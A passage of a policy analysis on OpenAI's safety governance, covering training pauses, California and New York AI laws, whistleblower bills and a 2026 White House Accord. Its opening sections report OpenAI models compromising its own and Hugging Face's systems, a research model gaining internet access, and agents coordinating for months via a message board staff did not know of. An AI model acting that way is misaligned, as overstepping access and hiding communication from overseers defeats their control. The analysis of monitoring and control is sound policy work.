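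In a further pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the new controls. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In late September the company also halted the roll-out of a new model over safety concerns, and the Science Media Centre responded to the news with *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*.

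#### Did outside pressure cause them?

OpenAI was under heavy pressure by then. After the break-in, prominent safety experts had signed a public letter calling for a coordinated slowdown, and American lawmakers were pushing an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Siddiqui connected the company's new caution with resignations, security disclosures and viral warnings from former researchers.

The law had changed too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company handles serious risks under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's AI Act. The company's conduct in 2026 is therefore no longer purely a test of voluntary governance, as it largely was in 2023 and 2024. A company that ignored its own published threshold in August 2026 would have had to consider how regulators, as well as journalists, might respond.

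OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. Its models had compromised parts of its own research systems along with Hugging Face's, and any company would want to regain control of its network before training a stronger model on it. By September it was also short of computing power for paying customers, so a pause in training would have been less of a sacrifice than usual, though nobody has shown that the shortage influenced the decision.

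A pause is weaker evidence of a company's good faith when outside pressure could also explain it. Suppose that without such pressure, a company that keeps its promises would pause with probability 0.6 and one that does not with probability 0.1. A pause would then be six times as likely from the company that keeps its promises. If a break-in, a hostile press and new laws raised the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.6, a pause would be only 1.5 times as likely from that company.

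The September pause is somewhat better evidence than the August one. A model had got onto the internet, but OpenAI has described no damage on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in, and it still paused again within weeks of restarting. Pressure probably explains much of both decisions, but that does not mean the pauses were for show, since OpenAI gave up training time while its rivals were free to continue. The pauses are evidence against the strongest form of Saunders's claim, that no company could risk stopping alone.

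They are weaker evidence that voluntary safeguards were working. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that it had mainly monitored the work it considered most dangerous and had not covered all training with tools. Forlini reported that OpenAI's agents had worked together for months before the break-in, leaving notes for one another on a message board that the company's staff did not know about. The pause fixed a gap in the company's own rules.

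OpenAI's requests since then also support Saunders on balance. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, told reporters in August that companies and countries needed tools to coordinate a slowdown, and in September Altman discussed a joint pause with rival laboratories. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for "government interventions that shift incentives" so that safety keeps pace with capabilities. These requests may be partly strategic, since companies sometimes ask for rules that would burden their rivals more than themselves. Still, OpenAI would have no reason to ask governments to shift incentives if it thought those incentives already favoured caution.

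### How many companies have to fail?

Critics may not need to prove that voluntary governance generally fails. If one company's mistake could harm people everywhere, every company has to keep its promises. Suppose voluntary governance works fairly well and each of the nine companies in the index has only a 30% chance of breaking its promises. If the companies fail independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁹, or 96%. Even at 10% each, it is 61%.

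This argument is the strongest way to use OpenAI's record, because a single real failure is enough to show that each company's risk is not close to zero. But a broken promise is far less serious than a catastrophe, and most of the failures described here hurt nobody outside the company. The argument also applies only to harms that spread beyond a company's own customers, such as a model that escapes or helps someone attack critical systems.

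For harms that spread, the weakest companies matter more than the average one. Outsiders know about OpenAI from leaked documents, a trial, several investigative articles and dozens of former employees who have talked about it. They know much less about xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, the three companies that failed the index, and those companies may lack scandals only because few insiders have talked publicly.

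## What kind of rule would the argument support?

Even if the critics are right that voluntary governance failed at OpenAI and will fail at some of its rivals, they still need to choose a law and have a reason to think it would do better. The events at OpenAI exposed several different faults, and some proposed rules would have corrected none of them.

### Matching rules to failures

The simplest law would address the exit agreements. OpenAI used contracts to keep former employees quiet, and a legislature can tell courts not to enforce such contracts without needing an expert regulator to judge whether a model is dangerous. But ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, and *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that the risks that worried OpenAI's staff "weren't illegal yet". A useful law would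 therefore also protect people who warn of serious danger, and would treat a threat to their shares, or to their chance of selling them, as retaliation.

The compute pledge supports a rule that such pledges be precise. A law could require any company that makes one to publish a baseline, a schedule and a definition of what counts, and to report its spending on the pledge every year. It would not need to set the share at 20%, because nothing that happened at OpenAI shows what the right share is.

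If a rule penalizes companies for breaking specific promises, a company can protect itself by making vague promises or none. Legislators would therefore have to require every large developer to disclose a minimum amount of information, whatever it had promised.

The board's defeat had two causes, which need different remedies. The directors could not get reliable information from Altman, and an outside auditor reporting directly to them would have helped with that. They also could not make his dismissal last, because the staff threatened to move to Microsoft, and no auditor could have prevented that. A safety law for all large developers might have made that threat less serious, because it would have applied at Microsoft too, whereas OpenAI's mission bound only OpenAI. Even with such a law, the staff could still have forced the board to take Altman back.

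The rushed testing of GPT-4o supports a modest procedural rule, such as a minimum time for reviewers to study the results before a launch. The departures of safety staff don't support any particular rule, since people are free to resign.

These events don't support several more ambitious proposals. No model escaped human control at OpenAI in 2023 or 2024, so the controversies are not an argument for requiring developers to build an off switch. The Hugging Face break-in of 2026 is a much better argument for that. The controversies also don't show which models are dangerous, so they cannot justify licensing models above a certain size or pausing their development. The dispute over the Sky voice might support a law against imitating actors, but that law would not improve safety. There may be good reasons for some of these rules, but they have to come from the risks of the technology rather than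 OpenAI's conduct.

### The fight over SB 1047

SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, was the first major attempt to turn the critics' concerns into law. It would have required developers of the largest models to publish a safety protocol and protect whistleblowers. Developers would also have needed a way to turn off the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, read most of the bill as requiring companies to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it.

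OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter of 21 August signed by Jason Kwon. Kwon argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, and that federal agencies have the expertise to deal with them. Kwon wrote that states competing for the same few experts would weaken that effort, and that a patchwork of state laws could drive companies out of California. The letter listed the voluntary White House commitments among the federal efforts already under way.

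Two former employees, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), answered the next day in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*. They told Governor Gavin Newsom and legislative leaders that they had resigned because they lost trust in the company. Their evidence included the exit agreements, the early release of GPT-4 in India, a security breach and the departures of safety researchers. They acknowledged that none of this had caused a catastrophe, but argued that this was only because nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system.

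Their best argument, which did not depend on that list, was that SB 1047 mostly asked for things OpenAI had already promised the White House and the governments at Seoul. The main difference, they wrote, was that the company would have to show the public it was keeping its word. OpenAI's opposition therefore raised doubts about how firm those promises were. This inference is not conclusive, because a company can sincerely intend to keep a promise and still not want to argue in court about what it meant. But OpenAI is still in a difficult position, because Kwon's letter cited the voluntary commitments as a reason to hold off on a law that would have enforced much the same thing.

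The two men also responded to the call for federal rules. They wrote that Congress had shown no willingness to pass any, and that if it ever passed some, it could override California's law.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it covered only the most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting, and he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence.

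In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he called for safety protocols with clear and enforceable consequences. He was disputing which models to cover and how, not defending self-regulation, so he could have accepted everything the critics said about OpenAI and still vetoed the bill. Wiener replied that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

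### What California, New York and Congress did next

Newsom convened a working group, and Wiener wrote a second bill, SB 53, to carry out its recommendations. An analysis for the California State Assembly called it much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. As Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) sets out, it requires certain developers of frontier models to do four things:

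- publish a framework for managing the risks of their models;
- publish a report before releasing a new model;
- send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services;
- report critical safety incidents.

SB 53 also forbids contracts and policies that stop employees from disclosing catastrophic risks or violations of the law. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) lists the people they may tell: the attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors and authorised investigators. The list does not include journalists or the public. The law would have prevented OpenAI from using its exit agreements to stop staff from reporting to the attorney general, but it would not have protected Kokotajlo's right to criticise the company in public, which he risked nearly $2 million to keep.

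Late amendments weakened the bill. According to another analysis for the California Legislature, the amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, less than Kokotajlo alone stood to lose. They also removed risk assessments of models for internal use from the public disclosures, so only the Office of Emergency Services receives summaries, in confidence. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that the amendments narrowed who could claim protection. The final text covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.

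The loss of protection for contractors matters because AI companies often use them for red-teaming and safety evaluations, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) nevertheless credited the law with giving employees a secure channel for their concerns and requiring companies to tell them their rights.

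SB 53 would probably not have required OpenAI to keep its compute pledge. The law requires a company to follow its published framework, but the company can announce a research budget in a blog post and leave that budget out of the framework.

New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. It requires large developers to publish safety protocols and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act was due to take effect in January 2027. New York could rely on its existing law to protect whistleblowers. LawAI describes that law as broader than California's general protections because it covers contractors and warnings about dangers to public health and safety.

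The link between OpenAI's conduct and these two state laws is only an inference. The laws' disclosure rules suit the problems OpenAI's critics described, but legislators had other reasons to want them. In SB 53's findings, for example, the California Legislature cites the working group's report and testimony from hearings as evidence that AI models are becoming powerful enough to pose catastrophic risks.

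Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, including Brian Schatz, who had led the senators' letter to Altman the previous summer. The press release from Grassley's office cites his own letter to Altman about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements as background. LawAI also credits the controversy over the exit papers with persuading lawmakers that existing law had gaps. Grassley's letter also cited the rushed testing of GPT-4o, according to the Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), but his bill deals only with whistleblowers.

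The bill fits the exit agreements better than SB 53 does. It covers former employees as well as current ones. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Coons's office, says it protects reports of a company's failure to respond to substantial dangers, even when no one has broken a law. Legisletter's *S. 1792* adds that employees could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and that victims of retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay. Like SB 53, the bill protects reports to people in authority but does not give anyone a general right to criticise an employer in public.

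Congress has not passed the bill. As of June 2026, Legisletter had recorded no Senate action since the bill was referred to a committee in May 2025, and the National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for it in October. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Would a statute do better?

A broken promise shows that voluntary governance failed, but regulation might fail too. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often come to control the agencies that regulate them and turn the rules to their own benefit. Even an honest agency may know less than the companies it supervises. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, the US aviation regulator had delegated much of the plane's certification to Boeing employees. An AI regulator would also be tempted to delegate, because most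 of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

AI companies already try to shape the rules. In August 2025, Lehane wrote to Newsom on OpenAI's behalf about letting companies satisfy California's rules by following federal or international ones (*Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, 2025). The case for this is respectable because duplicate rules waste effort. But if a company can meet its legal duty by joining a voluntary framework, the law becomes self-regulation again.

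The penalties are also small. A fine deters a company only if its amount times the chance of being caught exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. If the chance of being caught is 50%, California's maximum fine of $1 million has an expected cost of $500,000. OpenAI was reportedly seeking funds in September 2026 at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Delaying an important launch by a week would very probably cost it more than the fine. The publicity of an official finding may therefore deter the company more than the fine.

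Laws like SB 53 also share a weakness with the promises they enforce, because companies still write their own frameworks. These laws require companies to follow their published policies but cannot stop them from weakening those policies, as four leading developers did when they retreated from their pledges to pause.

These objections are stronger against some laws than others. Licensing would need a regulator able to judge which models are safe, and the OpenAI record contains no evidence that governments can do this. Publication rules depend much less on a capable regulator, since journalists and rival researchers can help check what a company has disclosed. A ban on silencing employees depends on one least, because an employee with a lawyer could enforce it even if an industry-friendly official never did. OpenAI's record therefore best supports the laws that rely least on a regulator's ability.

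Defenders of self-regulation can reply that OpenAI fixed its exit agreements within days of Piper's first article, without any new law. But the secrecy clause had hidden the threat for years, and publicity led to a change only after someone was willing to risk losing a large amount of money.

### Can companies repair self-regulation?

A more constructive defence is that OpenAI's safeguards were badly designed and that companies can build better ones. Nicholas Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, made detailed proposals for such safeguards a month after the veto. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) compared safety teams to bodies such as the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president cannot dismiss them without cause, and the bank funds itself from interest on government securities.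 It can therefore resist a president who wants an economic boom before an election.

OpenAI's safety staff had no such protection. Under the Preparedness Framework at the time, the chief executive appointed the Safety Advisory Group after consulting the board, and its membership changed every year. If the group decided that a risk was not real, it could recommend doing nothing. So the directors relied on people chosen by the chief executive for the information they needed to supervise him. Caputo proposed that the board ratify appointments to these teams, that members be protected from removal, and that the company set aside money for the teams that does not depend on its growth.

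These changes would have helped in 2024. With its own fund, the Superalignment team would not have had to ask McGrew for chips every quarter. Protection against removal would have required OpenAI to justify dismissing a safety researcher to someone other than the managers the researcher had criticised.

The comparison with the Federal Reserve fails in one important way. Congress wrote the Fed's protections into law, so a president cannot repeal them alone, but a company's board can usually rewrite the company's own rules. The board may not last either. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff and main investor replaced most of its board in five days. Safety teams that depend on the board for their independence would be only as secure as the board. Caputo admitted that such institutions might not be enough and that some external regulation would still be necessary.

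OpenAI's 2025 restructuring suggests a way around this difficulty. The power of Kolter's committee to halt a release is a concession to two state attorneys general, so the company cannot treat it as a purely internal rule. But the attorneys general had this leverage only because OpenAI began as a charity, and most of its rivals did not.

After grading companies on the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues recommended that future voluntary commitments be more specific and make clear who is responsible when several companies contribute to one AI system. They also wanted companies to publish evidence that they are meeting their commitments, in a form outsiders can verify. A company could still withdraw such a pledge, but it could no longer quietly redefine it, as OpenAI did with its compute pledge.

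### The White House Accord as a test

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The accord is the most important recent attempt to repair self-regulation. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements, though it allows that codifying the measures in law may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Basu reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

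The Accord calls for four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports from all three and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

At first the Accord had no dates. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors and set up their internal teams by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Each company should also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the end of January, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

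| Weakness at OpenAI | What the Accord provides | Would it correct the weakness? |
|---|---|---|
| Directors lacked reliable information about safety | Internal teams and outside auditors report to a board committee | Largely, if the auditors are independent |
| Directors could not make their decision last | Nothing | No |
| Outsiders could not check the compute pledge | Audits of model controls, not of research budgets | No |
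| Exit agreements silenced former staff | Nothing | No |
| The GPT-4o launch date came before the test results | Audits of whether controls work | Only in part, as it sets no minimum time for testing |
| Executives reportedly dismissed warnings about monitoring in 2026 | A team to see that problems are fixed, under the board committee | Probably, if the committee hears the warnings |

The Accord's main strength is that it gives directors sources of information other than the chief executive. An auditor could have told Toner and her colleagues how OpenAI's safety processes were really working.

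The value of this depends on the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define who may do the work, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could have the same firm design and assess its controls, or exclude the main risks from the audit. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the criticism is sound. Under the Accord, auditors also report their findings to a board committee, and nobody has to publish them. The public might therefore have to rely on the company's account of what an outside expert found, as it did with the WilmerHale review.

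The Accord's six signatories are all American. Of the three companies that failed the 2026 safety index, the Accord covers xAI but not DeepSeek or Mistral.

Auditors also depend on what employees tell them, and the Accord doesn't protect those employees. Korbak said OpenAI fired him over how he had communicated with METR, its outside auditor, though the company denies that the firings were about safety concerns. SB 53 protects reports to officials and superiors, but a private auditor may not count as either. In January 2027, an engineer who notices that the auditors have missed something could still be taking a risk by telling them.
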